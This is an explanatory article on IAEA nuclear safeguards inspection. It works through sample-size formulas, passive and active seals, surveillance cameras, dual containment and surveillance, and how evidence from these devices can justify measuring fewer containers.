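# Using seals and cameras to reduce inspection sample sizes, from nuclear stores to AI server racks

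## Why inspectors measure a sample, and what seals and cameras add

Nuclear safeguards are technical checks by an outside body to confirm that a state is not turning civil nuclear material into weapons. In most of the world, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries them out. Its inspectors visit reactors, fuel plants and stores, compare the operator's records with what they find, and measure some of the material themselves. Measuring takes time and equipment, so they also leave seals on containers and cameras in store rooms. If the seals are intact at the next visit and the recordings show nothing unexplained, the inspectors have reason to believe that the material they measured last time is still there, so they can remeasure less of it.

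### What the inspectors look for

Many facilities keep nuclear material in separate, closed pieces, called items, such as fuel assemblies, cans or drums. An item's contents should not change while it is on the site. Most reactors work this way, and so do stores for reactor fuel.

Inspectors cannot confirm that the material is there just by counting items. A state could take material and hide the loss by replacing an item with a dummy, or by emptying a container and returning it to its shelf without changing the ledger. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists both methods of concealment. Inspectors can detect the second only by measuring an emptied container and comparing the result with the operator's figure.

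Inspectors therefore start by supposing that somebody has taken material, then work out what traces this would leave and look for them. In a booklet on safeguards at fuel cycle facilities, IAEA (1985) described this as testing diversion hypotheses and compared it with airport security, where staff treat any bag as a possible carrier of a prohibited item without suspecting a particular passenger.

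The hypothesis specifies an amount, usually the significant quantity. This is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be ruled out. In the IAEA glossary it is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon. These figures allow for losses in conversion and manufacture, so they are not critical masses.

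A defect is an item whose real content differs from its declared content. A gross defect is missing all or most of the declared material. A partial defect still holds a substantial fraction of it. A bias defect is missing only a small fraction.

The distinction matters because a thief can choose how widely to spread the theft. Suppose that each container in a store should hold 0.8 kg of plutonium. To collect 8 kg, the thief can empty 10 containers, take half the contents of 20, or take 5 per cent from each of 200. The last plan leaves defects almost everywhere, so nearly any sample will include one, but only a precise measurement will detect it. The first plan leaves few defects, which a simple instrument can detect if the inspector happens to check one of the emptied containers.

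### How many items to measure

Inspectors first sort the items into strata. A stratum is a group of items with similar physical and chemical characteristics, from which they draw one sample. For each stratum the IAEA glossary gives this formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up to the next whole number

n is the number of items to measure, and N is the number of items in the stratum. β is the chance inspectors are willing to take of missing a diversion. D is the smallest number of defects that adds up to the amount of concern. Inspectors calculate it by dividing that amount by the average content of an item and rounding up.

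If inspectors pick n items at random out of N, they miss any given defect with probability 1 − n/N. If the misses were independent, they would miss all D defects with probability (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. The formula is an approximation because the misses are not quite independent. Inspectors do not measure the same item twice, so once they have missed one defect, slightly fewer unmeasured places remain for the others. The exact probability comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes sampling without replacement.

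Inspectors size the sample to achieve a detection probability of 1 − β, called the verification level. The glossary lists 0.9 (high), 0.5 (medium) and 0.2 (low) as common levels.

Suppose a store holds 300 containers, and a thief must empty 10 of them to obtain the amount of concern. The plutonium containers above are one example, but the numbers are the same for any store with the same N and D.

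| Verification level | β | Formula before rounding | Containers to measure | Exact chance that the sample includes one of the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.7 | 62 | 0.905 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20.1 | 21 | 0.522 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 6.6 | 7 | 0.213 |

The approximation slightly overestimates the sample needed at the high and medium levels. The exact calculation requires 61 measurements at the high level, 20 at the medium level and the same 7 at the low level. In 1985 the IAEA used a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent when planning its accountancy measures. At 95 per cent the same store would need 78 measurements.

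The sample size depends heavily on the number of defects, D. If a single container held the whole amount of concern, D would be 1 and inspectors would have to measure 270 of the 300 containers to reach the 0.9 level. If a thief had to empty 30 containers to get that amount, 23 measurements would be enough. For a given D, the sample is a fixed share of the store. When D is 10, inspectors must measure about a fifth of the containers to reach the 0.9 level, whether the store holds 300 or 600. A larger store therefore takes proportionally more work if each container holds the same amount of material.

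Inspectors also sort containers into strata because the sample size depends on D. Suppose 100 of the 300 containers hold 1.6 kg of plutonium each and the other 200 hold 0.4 kg each. The average is still 0.8 kg, so the formula still gives 62. But a thief can collect 8 kg from 5 of the richer containers, and a random sample of 62 from the whole store has only a 0.69 probability of including at least one of those 5. Inspectors remove the thief's advantage by treating the two groups as separate strata and sampling each.

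The figure of 0.9 assumes that the inspectors choose containers at random, so that the operator cannot know in advance which ones they will open, and that there are at least D defects. A thief who empties 5 containers instead of 10 obtains only half the amount of concern, but has a lower risk of detection, 0.69.

The third condition is that the instrument recognises every defect it measures. The IAEA glossary defines detection probability as the chance of selecting at least one defect and also recognising it by measurement, but the formula covers only selection. If an instrument recognised an emptied container only eight times in ten, 62 measurements would give a detection probability of about 0.84. When measurement error is too large to ignore, inspectors divide the total sample among methods suited to gross, partial and bias defects. They try to keep the most precise measurements few, which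 is possible because a thief who takes a little from each container has to disturb many containers. For the 200 shaved containers, 4 precise measurements would reach the high level.

A detection probability of 0.9 means that if 10 containers were empty, the inspectors would find out nine times in ten. A clean result does not mean there is a 90 per cent chance that the store is intact. That chance also depends on how likely a theft was before the inspection, which the formula does not include.

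### What seals and cameras add

The formula's only inputs are the size of the stratum, the number of defects and the accepted risk. An inspector who measured 62 containers last year must measure 62 again this year to reach the same level, because the formula does not include earlier measurements or anything that happened in the interval between visits. Containment and surveillance (C/S) supply evidence about that interval.

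The IAEA glossary defines containment as the structural features of a facility, the containers or the equipment that prevent undetected access to items or undetected movement of them. A concrete wall, a welded lid and a steel drum can all be containment. Surveillance is the collection of information by inspectors on site or by recording devices, mainly cameras. A seal is a tamper-indicating device that joins the movable parts of a container, so that nobody can reach the contents without opening the seal or breaking the container. A thief may be able to cut the seal in seconds, but its purpose is to make sure the inspector later sees the cut.

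All three help maintain what inspectors call continuity of knowledge. The glossary uses this phrase throughout its definitions but has no entry for it. It means having unbroken grounds for believing that an item inspectors verified earlier is still the same item in the same state.

During an inspection, C/S stops an operator from presenting the same item twice. It also protects the agency's own instruments and papers, and it can "freeze" unmeasured material until an inspector gets to it. Most importantly for the size of later samples, C/S can confirm that a previously verified inventory has not changed and so "reduce the need for remeasurement", in the glossary's words. Richter's *Containment and Surveillance*, a survey of the techniques and their legal basis, similarly describes C/S as preserving measurement results that inspectors have already obtained.

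An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened the container since an inspector closed it, but it doesn't show what was inside at the time. If the container held a dummy item, the seal could remain intact with the dummy still inside. Later reliance on seals or cameras therefore depends on baseline verification, the measurement that inspectors make before they seal or watch the items.

C/S evidence also differs from a measurement. Checking a seal shows only whether there are signs of tampering. The IAEA notes that a C/S anomaly, such as a broken seal, does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material, and that measuring the material provides the final answer. In 1985 the IAEA already expected most anomalies to have innocent causes, such as recording or measurement errors.

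### The legal standing of seals and cameras

The same ranking appears in the law. Most states without nuclear weapons have accepted safeguards under agreements that follow a 1972 model text, INFCIRC/153. It sets the objective as the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. It allows inspectors to independently measure all the material under the agreement and to apply surveillance and containment. The IAEA treats nuclear material accountancy, which means keeping records of quantities and independently checking them, as the measure "of fundamental importance", with C/S as a complement.

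Richter traced this ranking through the agreement between the IAEA and the non-nuclear-weapon states of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, which derives from the model. Under it, inspectors may attach seals and install cameras where a facility's detailed arrangements provide for it, and they are to use C/S to concentrate their measurements at key points. Richter concluded that C/S has an auxiliary role under the agreement. Seals and cameras register anomalies while no inspector is present but do not themselves establish a diversion.

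He also thought that the ranking was out of date. The negotiators had in mind reactors and fuel plants where an inspector could walk up to an item and measure it. Much material has since gone into heavily shielded pipework and thick-walled casks that nobody intends to open for regular stocktaking, so inspectors at such sites rely more on C/S. But Richter held that one can state a detection probability only for facilities where inspectors periodically measure the material. There is no equivalent of the sample-size formula for camera recordings, so anyone who wants to use them to reduce measurements has to estimate how much assurance the recordings provide.

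The law does limit inspections more tightly when a store is sealed. Under the model agreement, according to the IAEA, routine inspections must be kept to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards, and every facility has a ceiling. The smallest holdings are limited to one routine inspection a year. A sealed store is limited to 50 person-days a year, where a person-day is one inspector's access to a site for up to eight hours. For other facilities with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the ceiling is at least 450 person-days a year. These are upper limits, not estimates of actual effort, but the drafters plainly expected a sealed store to need far less attention.

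If inspectors visit the 300 containers once a year for ten years and measure 62 each time, they make 620 measurements. If they measure 62 on the first visit and 7 on each of the other nine, they make 125. But a thief still needs only 10 containers, and an inspector relying on 7 measurements alone would have an almost four in five chance of missing the theft at any one visit. The seals and cameras have to make up the difference, whether one device covers each way out or two independent ones do.

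## The first measurement, and the seals and cameras that preserve it

To remeasure 7 containers next year instead of 62, inspectors have to prepare at this year's baseline verification. They match the containers to the operator's list, measure a sample, examine the containers for openings, attach seals and record which seal is on which container. They then install cameras and check that at least one device covers each way of removing material.

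### Measuring and sealing a container

The operator's list gives each container's number, location in the store and declared content. Inspectors compare the list with the shelves because next year's inspectors will have to find the same containers. An accurate measurement of a container won't help them if somebody could have moved its label to another one.

The inspectors draw their sample at random and measure the containers in it, often without opening them. For plutonium they can use neutron coincidence counting. Plutonium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, and a split usually releases several neutrons at almost the same moment. The instrument counts neutrons that arrive together, which separates them from neutrons that other sources emit at random times. The IAEA describes the rate of these coincidences in its glossary as directly related to the amount of fissionable material. Plutonium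 isotopes split at different rates, so inspectors also need to know the isotope mixture, which they can work out from the energies of the gamma rays from the container.

Neither instrument weighs the plutonium, so technicians calibrate such instruments on similar items whose contents a laboratory has already measured by chemical analysis. A mistake in the calibration affects every later reading.

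For each container, the inspectors subtract their own figure from the operator's and divide by the operator's. If the operator declares 0.80 kg and the instrument gives 0.78 kg, the difference is 2.5 per cent. An instrument with a typical error of 2 per cent would produce a difference that large about one time in five, so inspectors would not call it a defect. If the instrument gives 0.40 kg, the difference is 50 per cent and they would investigate.

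The IAEA treats a sealing system as three components: the containment around the material, the means of attaching the seal, and the seal itself. Inspectors must examine all three, since an undamaged seal on the lid is worth little if there is a hole in the base. To avoid lifting a heavy container at every visit to see its underside, they can attach a seal between the container and an immovable object. If that seal is still intact later, nobody has moved the container to get at its base. In 2024, inspectors used a laser mapping system to verify the containment of large casks of spent reactor fuel in Canada, the IAEA reported in August 2025.

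The inspectors then run a loop of wire or optical fibre through the lid and body of the container and close the loop with a seal. They have to do this before anyone else can reach the contents. If a measured container is left overnight in an unwatched room, a seal attached the next morning can't show whether the contents changed during the night. When the work takes several days, inspectors can use adhesive paper seals, which the IAEA listed in 2001 for short applications, or keep the containers under surveillance.

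Finally, inspectors record the seal's identity and the container it belongs to. Richter's requirements for seals include this archive, where inspectors store a seal's data when they attach it and retrieve the data for comparison at the next check. Without the record, the next inspector could see that a seal was intact but would not know whether it was the original.

### What a seal cannot correct

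In the baseline verification, inspectors measure 62 of the 300 containers. They have to seal all 300, or the room that holds them, because a thief would take from any left unsealed. For the 238 unmeasured containers, the seals preserve only a conclusion drawn from the sample.

Seals cannot reveal a theft that happened before they were applied. If a thief emptied 10 containers before the inspectors arrived, the sample of 62 misses all 10 with a probability of 0.095. If the inspectors return every year and check only the seals, they will find them intact each time, and the probability of having missed the theft will stay at 0.095. More seals, or better ones, would not reduce it, because the theft stays hidden without anyone touching the containers again.

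Taking a few new measurements at each later visit reduces the probability that the theft goes undetected. If the inspectors remeasure 7 containers at each of the next nine visits, chosen afresh from the whole store, each visit has a 0.787 probability of missing all 10. The probability that the theft escapes the first sample and all nine later ones is 0.095 × 0.787⁹, or about 0.011. The 7 measurements are far fewer than the initial 62, but they are the only part of the later visits that can correct a mistake made at the first.

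Inspectors could instead measure all 300 containers at the start. Measuring 7 of them again at each of nine later visits would bring the total to 363 measurements in ten years, compared with 125 if they start with a sample. The extra work is most worthwhile when the containers will stay closed for a long time.

Measuring every container doesn't help if the instrument is too imprecise to detect the defect. If its typical error on a container is 5 per cent, and the thief has taken 5 per cent from each of 200 containers, almost every reading will look normal. Inspectors may still notice the loss by averaging the readings, because random errors partly cancel. Among 62 containers the average shortfall would be about 3.3 per cent, around five times the random error that remains in the average.

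This fails if all the readings are wrong in the same direction. The IAEA distinguishes random errors, which shrink when inspectors repeat a measurement, from systematic errors, which do not. An instrument that reads 3 per cent high would hide nearly all of the loss. If the inspectors then seal the containers, they preserve the error, and remeasuring with the same calibration would repeat it.

Some material may never be measured again, such as spent fuel that an operator has welded into a canister for long-term storage. For such cases, the IAEA describes a "near real time" system that compares the operator's declarations with data from safeguards equipment and, if they match, notifies the operator before welding begins.

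### Passive and active seals

A passive seal has no electronic circuit to monitor it, and inspectors can use it only once. It closes a loop of wire or fibre and carries an identification number and markings unique to that seal. To verify it, an inspector checks the loop and the seal's body for damage and compares the markings with the archived record. The comparison is needed to detect a replacement seal of the same model, which would also look undamaged.

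The agency's best-known passive seal is a metal cap called the E-CAP. Richter traced it to a United States Internal Revenue Service seal that the agency was using by autumn 1966. Brookhaven National Laboratory later developed soldering techniques to make it harder to tamper with. Inspectors normally have to replace the seal and send the old one to headquarters in Vienna, so they leave the site before they know the result.

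The newer Field Verifiable Passive Seal (FVPS) removes that delay, because inspectors can check it where it is attached. In August 2025 the IAEA was still gradually replacing the E-CAP with the FVPS.

An active seal contains a battery-powered circuit that continuously monitors the loop, which is often an optical fibre. The circuit records when the loop opens and closes, and the inspector can reuse the seal. According to the IAEA, cryptography protects both the seal's identity and its data. Inspectors can read the log on site, or remotely if the equipment allows it.

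A broken passive seal shows that somebody opened the container at some point since the last check, which may have been a year ago. An active seal logs the time of each opening, so inspectors can match the opening to the operator's records and to the camera images from that time. An operator can therefore open a container for routine work without casting doubt on the whole period since the last check. The log doesn't show what anyone did while the container was open, so inspectors still need the images or a new measurement.

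Richter described VACOSS, an early electronic seal of this kind developed by the German research centre at Jülich. The IAEA and Euratom used it after 1990, and the IAEA began to retire it in 2006. By August 2025 the IAEA had started to replace a later model, the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS), with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal (AUAS), and had installed the new seal in eight facilities in four states. It settled the design of a wireless version in 2024.

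### How often a camera must take a picture

A seal covers one closure, while a camera can cover a room. The camera records people, cranes and vehicles as well as containers, so inspectors can use it to check whether the work in a store matches what the operator has declared. But a camera that takes still pictures records nothing between them.

According to the IAEA's 2001 glossary, inspectors set the interval between a camera's pictures by estimating how long the activity of interest takes within its field of view. Suppose that moving a container from its shelf to the door takes at least 12 minutes. A camera that takes a picture every 5 minutes will record the move at least twice. One that takes a picture every 20 minutes will record it with a probability of at least 12/20, or 0.6, provided the thief doesn't know when the pictures are taken and so can't time the move to fall between them.

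Cameras can take pictures at random intervals so that nobody can predict them, but inspectors must still keep every interval below 12 minutes to be sure of recording the move. If some intervals are longer, a lucky thief could still avoid being recorded.

The length of the film limited how often early cameras could take a picture. Richter gave three months as an example of how long a device might have to work without an inspector. The later Minolta XL-400 film cameras held 7,200 frames, which over 90 days allows one picture every 18 minutes, so the 12-minute move could happen between pictures. An early video system held 180,000 frames, enough for one every 43 seconds, but inspectors then had the problem of reviewing them all.

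One solution is to record only when something in the scene changes. Richter reported that this can reduce the number of pictures by a factor of up to 20. A camera that takes a picture every 5 minutes produces 25,920 in 90 days, and a twentyfold reduction would leave about 1,300. But if the trigger misses a slow or partly hidden movement, there will be no picture of it to review.

### Light, genuine data and early warning of faults

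The camera also needs light. The IAEA listed both a broken seal and an interruption in a facility's lighting as possible causes of a "not acceptable" result, though in the lighting case the camera may have worked perfectly.

Inspectors must also know that the pictures are genuine. Authentication shows that data came from a particular device and that nobody has altered them. Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without permission. A state may want encryption to keep pictures of its plant private, but inspectors need authentication even when the pictures don't need to be secret. The IAEA does not base its conclusions on information from equipment if a security-critical component has been compromised.

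The camera's housing physically protects it. As the IAEA described it, inspectors can seal the housing, and a surface coating, such as anodised aluminium, shows attempts to tamper with it. The hinges are out of reach when the housing is closed, and guards protect the openings for cables and ventilation.

A camera can also break. If it fails on day 10 of a 90-day interval and nobody notices until the inspectors return, there are no pictures for 80 days. Equipment can therefore send regular state-of-health data, which show whether it is working and whether there are signs of tampering. If the agency receives these data daily and can send a technician within three days, the gap shrinks to about four days. The IAEA requires the data to arrive often enough for the agency to act within the time its inspection goals allow.

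Remote data transmission makes such a warning possible and saves inspectors from having to collect recordings on site. The equipment keeps its own recording as a backup. In August 2025 the IAEA said its remote and unattended systems had been vital to maintaining continuity of knowledge where inspectors' physical access was affected, particularly in Ukraine.

The agency also reported that the availability of its digital surveillance, measurement systems and electronic seals exceeded 99.9 per cent. It calculates availability as one minus the ratio of system failures to system uses, so the figure does not show how long each failure lasted. It also does not show how well the equipment reveals deliberate interference, which an inspector needs to know too.

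### How software selects the pictures

Inspectors usually let software choose which pictures they look at. They mark regions of interest in the camera's view, such as the doorway and the shelves, and leave out areas where movement is harmless. The software then selects the pictures in which something moves within those regions. The IAEA found that this shortened the review and identified relevant activity more reliably, which is plausible because it is hard to stay attentive through thousands of pictures of an empty room.

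If an inspector leaves a side door outside the regions, a container can pass through it on camera without the software selecting the picture. Selecting an irrelevant picture wastes a few seconds of the inspector's time, but leaving out a relevant one is a worse error because the inspector may never see it.

The agency also uses deep learning, in which software learns from example images to recognise objects. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised the method at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan, and it reported that the method substantially reduced inspectors' review time. It has built the method into its newer review program, Next Generation Surveillance Review. With support from the European Commission, it is adding another object-detection algorithm to complement its own.

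### How many devices the agency uses

In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities. The seal figure is the number checked during the year, not the number in place. Some were on the agency's own instruments or on critical equipment rather than on containers of nuclear material. The agency carried out 3,136 in-field verifications that year, so it checked about eight seals per verification on average.

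The number of seals the IAEA verifies each year has changed little. It was 25,900 in 2019, 27,900 in 2021 and 25,600 in 2022. The agency also maintained 1,425 cameras in 2019. Remote monitoring has grown more steadily, from 140 facilities in 2019 to 148 in 2021, 159 in 2022 and 165 in 2023.

These totals show the limits of sealing every item. If inspectors sealed all 300 containers in each store and checked every seal once a year, 87 such stores would use up the 2023 total. But in 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,150 in-field verifications at over 1,380 facilities and other locations.

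By mid-2025 the IAEA had almost finished replacing older systems with cameras based on two modules, DCM-C5 and DCM-A1. Its register of all safeguards equipment listed about 55,600 active items, which had cost more than €259 million and supported work at headquarters and in 59 states.

### Covering every way out

Inspectors decide where to put the devices by listing the plausible ways of removing material and checking that a device covers each one. Walls and floors block many of these routes, so inspectors concentrate on the openings, such as doors, hatches and lids. They can also seal the operator's crane so that nobody can use it to lift something out unnoticed.

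Suppose that the store of 300 containers has a main door, an emergency exit and a roof hatch. The table gives one possible arrangement.

| Way of removing material | Evidence from a seal or the structure | Evidence from a camera |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a container and carrying out its contents | Seal on the container | Camera above the shelves |
| Taking a whole container through the main door | Active seal on the door | Camera facing the door |
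| Using the emergency exit | Seal on the exit | Camera facing the exit |
| Lifting a container through the roof hatch | Seals on the hatch and crane | Camera above the shelves |
| Cutting through a wall | Inspectors' examination of the wall | Camera above the shelves |

In single C/S, at least one device covers each plausible path. In dual C/S, the IAEA requires two devices on each path that are functionally independent and cannot fail or be tampered with in the same way, such as two different types of seal, or seals combined with surveillance. The row for the wall would not strictly qualify as dual C/S, because it has a camera and an inspection instead of two devices.

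A store is only as well protected as its weakest path. If the emergency exit had no seal or camera, a thief would use it, and two devices on the main door would make no difference. Finding a path that has no device is therefore more urgent than adding a second device to a path that already has one.

A second device of the same kind may add little protection, because both can fail for the same reason. Inspectors may want two identical cameras in a room in case one breaks down, but the IAEA counts the second as a backup, which does not turn single C/S into dual. A power cut can darken the room for both cameras, and a software fault can affect both. Two seals of the same model may have the same weakness, so someone who can defeat one can probably defeat the other.

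Devices of different kinds can also share a weakness. An active seal and a camera work on different principles, but if both send their only records through one computer, a fault or an intruder there can affect both. Every path in the table depends on lighting, because each uses a camera for its second piece of evidence. If the lights fail for a weekend, the entire store loses its dual coverage, even if every seal is intact.

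Dual C/S means more equipment to install and maintain, and more evidence to review. The IAEA says it normally uses two devices where the material is difficult to verify, to increase confidence in the results and reduce the need to verify the material again. In the store of 300 small containers, where remeasuring is fairly easy, inspectors might prefer one device on each path and a somewhat larger sample.

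Instead of sealing every cask in a store, inspectors can install a laser curtain, which detects anything that crosses the boundary of a defined area. The IAEA had such systems at five facilities in four states by the end of 2024 and described them as an efficient alternative to individual seals. A shared barrier saves a great deal of checking, but a single unexplained intrusion puts every item behind it in doubt.

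### Testing equipment before inspectors rely on it

The IAEA uses equipment in inspections only after formally approving it in two stages. It first validates a device by establishing that the device has the required design characteristics and works safely and securely. It then authorises the device by establishing that the results are good enough to support verification. The agency has to validate a complete system even if it has already validated each component, because parts that work alone may not work together. The seven Canadian facilities that use deep learning have passed authorisation, while the Japanese facility had reached validation by mid-2025.

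Authorisation includes a vulnerability assessment, in which the agency, outside experts or both formally evaluate the equipment's security. For unattended systems, assessors consider whether an adversary could alter, remove or replace genuine data, or access them without permission. Testers have defeated some seals in trials, so an intact seal is strong evidence only if its model has withstood competent attempts to defeat it.

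The IAEA sometimes shares equipment with the state, a regional authority or the operator. This saves money, but one of the parties sharing a camera may be the party under inspection. The IAEA therefore authorises such equipment only for specified uses and sets out procedures to keep its own conclusions independent. In its August 2025 report, it listed surveillance cameras and related hardware for joint use among the support it had received from state and regional authorities.

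Validation and authorisation, as the agency defines them, do not give the probability that a device will reveal a removal. An inspector choosing between 7 and 21 measurements needs at least an estimate of that probability, and has to combine it with what the seals and pictures show at the next visit.

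## Checking the seals and choosing the smaller sample

Before inspectors draw a sample, they review what the seals and cameras show about the period since their last visit, because the number of containers they measure depends on that evidence.

### The review and its three results

The inspectors check each seal and container on the shelves against the seal records from the last visit. They also compare the openings recorded by any active seal with the work the operator reported.

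Inspectors need to establish from the recordings whether the cameras worked for the whole interval. Richter noted that automatic checks of a system's performance became possible only when video replaced film. Inspectors also need to check whether the pictures agree with the operator's declarations. If the operator declared 14 container movements and the pictures show 15, somebody has to explain the extra one.

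The IAEA's 2001 glossary distinguishes three results of this review. The result is acceptable if the device worked as specified, its data confirm the operator's declarations and there is no evidence of tampering. For dual C/S, both devices must meet all three conditions, which makes an acceptable result harder to obtain. If each device has a 0.95 chance of working all year without a fault, and faults are independent, the chance that both do is about 0.90.

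If the result is not acceptable, for example because a seal is broken, the agency must carry out the follow-up actions in its safeguards approach for the facility.

An inconclusive result can come from ordinary work that the operator declared to the agency in advance. For example, a crane might stand in front of a camera for two days during a repair. Nobody has broken a rule or damaged a device, but the pictures can't show that the containers behind the crane stayed on their shelves.

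Inspectors can't tell from an acceptable result how much to rely on it. If nobody touches the store all year, a camera that a careful thief could evade half the time gets the same result as a pair of devices that would catch almost anyone.

### Checking a sample of the seals

A seal check finds a seal either intact or not, so inspectors can treat it like a simple measurement that looks for emptied containers. They can also check only a random sample of the seals. If a thief has opened 10 of the 300 containers, a sample of 62 seals has a 0.905 probability of including at least one of them, the same as for measurements.

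Inspectors must also recognise when a seal has been opened or replaced. If they do so nine times in ten, checking 62 seals reveals the theft with a probability of about 0.88. If a poor seal lets them do so only two times in ten, checking 62 gives a probability of about 0.34, and checking all 300 gives only 0.89. Sampling therefore suits seals that inspectors can check reliably. It saves the most work with the older metal seals, which inspectors have to replace and send to Vienna.

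Checking fewer seals also causes fewer false alarms. The agency's Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI) identified the probability of a false alarm as one of four quantities when it tried to quantify the objective of safeguards, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. If wear and dirt made one sound seal in a hundred look suspicious, an inspector who checked all 300 would have a 0.95 probability of at least one false alarm, compared with 0.46 for an inspector who checked 62.

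### Turning seal and camera evidence into a sample size

Let q be the C/S detection probability, the chance that seals and cameras would reveal a theft that took place since the last visit. A thief escapes only if the seals and cameras fail to reveal the theft and the measurements also miss it. If these two failures are independent, the chance that the thief escapes is

(1 − q) × β

where β is the chance that the measurements miss the theft. For an overall detection probability of 0.9, this product must be at most 0.1. So β can be as large as 0.1/(1 − q), and the measurements need a verification level of only

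1 − 0.1/(1 − q)

Putting this β into the earlier sample-size formula gives

n = N × (1 − (0.1/(1 − q))^(1/D))

For the store of 300 containers, where a thief must empty 10, the results are:

| C/S detection probability (q) | Verification level the measurements need | Containers to measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 62 |
| 0.2 | 0.875 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 45 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 27 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 21 |
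| 0.875 | 0.2 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Seals and cameras that would catch half of all thefts reduce the sample only from 62 measurements to 45. Most of the saving comes at high values of q, the probability that the seals and cameras would catch a theft. Raising q from 0.75 to 0.875 cuts the sample from 27 to 7. This is a problem because an inspector would have to know q to within a few hundredths to choose between those samples.

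The sample size also depends on the target detection probability. Lenka Kollar and colleagues wrote in *Safeguards Approaches for Very Long-Term Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel*, a report for Argonne National Laboratory, that the agency usually seeks a probability of at least 90 per cent, and most often 95 per cent. With a target of 0.95, a q of 0.875 requires 27 measurements instead of 7.

The 0.9 detection probability applies to the inspection plan as a whole, before anyone knows what the seals will show. Once the inspectors have an acceptable result, any theft must have evaded the seals and cameras, and 7 measurements would find it with a probability of only 0.21.

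The formula also shows how much a second device reduces the sample. Suppose a seal would reveal a theft with a probability of 0.5 and a camera with a probability of 0.75. Inspectors would measure 45 containers with the seal alone and 27 with the camera alone. If the devices fail independently, the probability that both miss the theft is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, so q is 0.875 and the sample falls to 7. But if there is a one in ten chance that a single event, such as a power cut, disables both, q falls to about 0.79 and the sample rises to 22.

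Inspectors should use the value of q for the weakest route. If seals and cameras have a 0.95 probability of revealing a theft through the main door but only a 0.5 probability of revealing one through the emergency exit, the inspectors should plan for 0.5 and measure 45 containers. Averaging the two probabilities would make the sample too small.

### When the seals fail separately or together

To reach 10 containers, the thief has to defeat 10 seals. Suppose again that the seals are poor, so inspectors have only a 0.2 probability of noticing each defeated one. If their chances of noticing each one are independent, they miss all 10 with a probability of 0.8^10, or about 0.11. Then q is 0.89, and they need to measure only 3 containers.

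The same 0.2 could instead mean there is a probability of 0.8 that the thief has found a way to open this model of seal without leaving a trace. That method would work on all 10 seals, so checking more of them would not improve the inspectors' chance of detecting the theft. In that case q is 0.2 and they have to measure 57 containers.

Inspectors will rarely be sure whether the seals share a weakness or fail separately. If they thought there was a one in ten chance of a shared weakness, q would be about 0.82 and they would have to measure 17 containers. Even a small doubt about the seal's design therefore requires several times as many measurements. To choose a sample, inspectors need to know from the test report both what share of the seals testers defeated and whether the successes came from one method or from occasional luck.

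If the seals fail independently, they make it riskier to spread a theft over many containers. A thief who took half the contents of 20 containers would have to defeat 20 seals, and inspectors would notice at least one defeated seal with a probability of 0.99. Seals help much less when each container holds a lot. If one container held the whole amount of concern, the thief would need to defeat only one seal, and sealing would only reduce the number of containers inspectors have to measure from 270 to 263.

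The formula also assumes that the measurements don't fail for the same reason as the seals. Inspectors sometimes leave instruments at a site under the agency's own seals. A thief who can defeat those seals may be able to alter the instruments as well as empty the containers. If the measurements failed every time the seals failed, 45 measurements with a q of 0.5 would give an overall detection probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9. Inspectors can reduce this risk by bringing the instruments with them, or by testing them on a reference item they have kept elsewhere.

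The way inspectors choose containers can create a similar link. Suppose they check 62 seals, recognise a bad seal nine times in ten, and then measure 7 containers. If they draw the 7 at random from the whole store, the overall detection probability is about 0.90. If they draw them only from the 62 whose seals they checked, perhaps for convenience, it is about 0.88, because the measurements mostly repeat the seal check and give no information about the other 238 containers.

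*Evaluating Penetration Monitoring Systems* (Markin, 1981) proposed a way to find a thief's best strategy against a monitoring system and then calculate the probability that the system would detect a thief who used it. Markin, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, extended earlier methods by modelling both correlated and uncorrelated errors in radiation monitors.

### Whether anyone can know q

Richter raised a deeper objection than correlated errors. He considered C/S auxiliary and held that nobody can state a detection probability without periodic measurements. He also doubted that the figure was significant for large commercial processing plants, because the detection probability falls as the amount of material grows.

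His objection applies to q, because nobody derives q by counting and sampling. A calculation that starts with "q is 0.875" is only as reliable as the judgement behind that number. The objection does not undermine the 62 measurements in the first row of the table, since the inspectors can measure every container in that store.

The IAEA describes what a C/S system can do without giving a probability. The 2001 glossary defines C/S technical capability as the expected performance of C/S in a specific application. To assess it, the agency considers which of the operator's data the system can confirm and whether the equipment is sensitive, reliable and tamper-resistant enough. It also considers how technicians will install and service the devices, how often inspectors will review the data and how to prevent false alarms.

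Testers can help estimate q by repeatedly trying to get material past the seals and cameras. If inspectors caught every attempt, 23 attempts would be enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that q is at least 0.875. If they missed one, the testers would need 37 attempts in all to show the same thing. But the result applies only to the methods the testers tried, and q could be lower for a thief with a better method or years to prepare.

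The calculation is more useful in reverse. An inspector who proposes to measure 7 containers can work out that the plan needs q to be at least 0.875, then judge whether that is plausible for this store. The next table gives the overall detection probability if the true q is lower.

| Containers measured | q is really 0 | q is really 0.2 | q is really 0.5 | q is really 0.875 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
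| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 21 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 45 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 62 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

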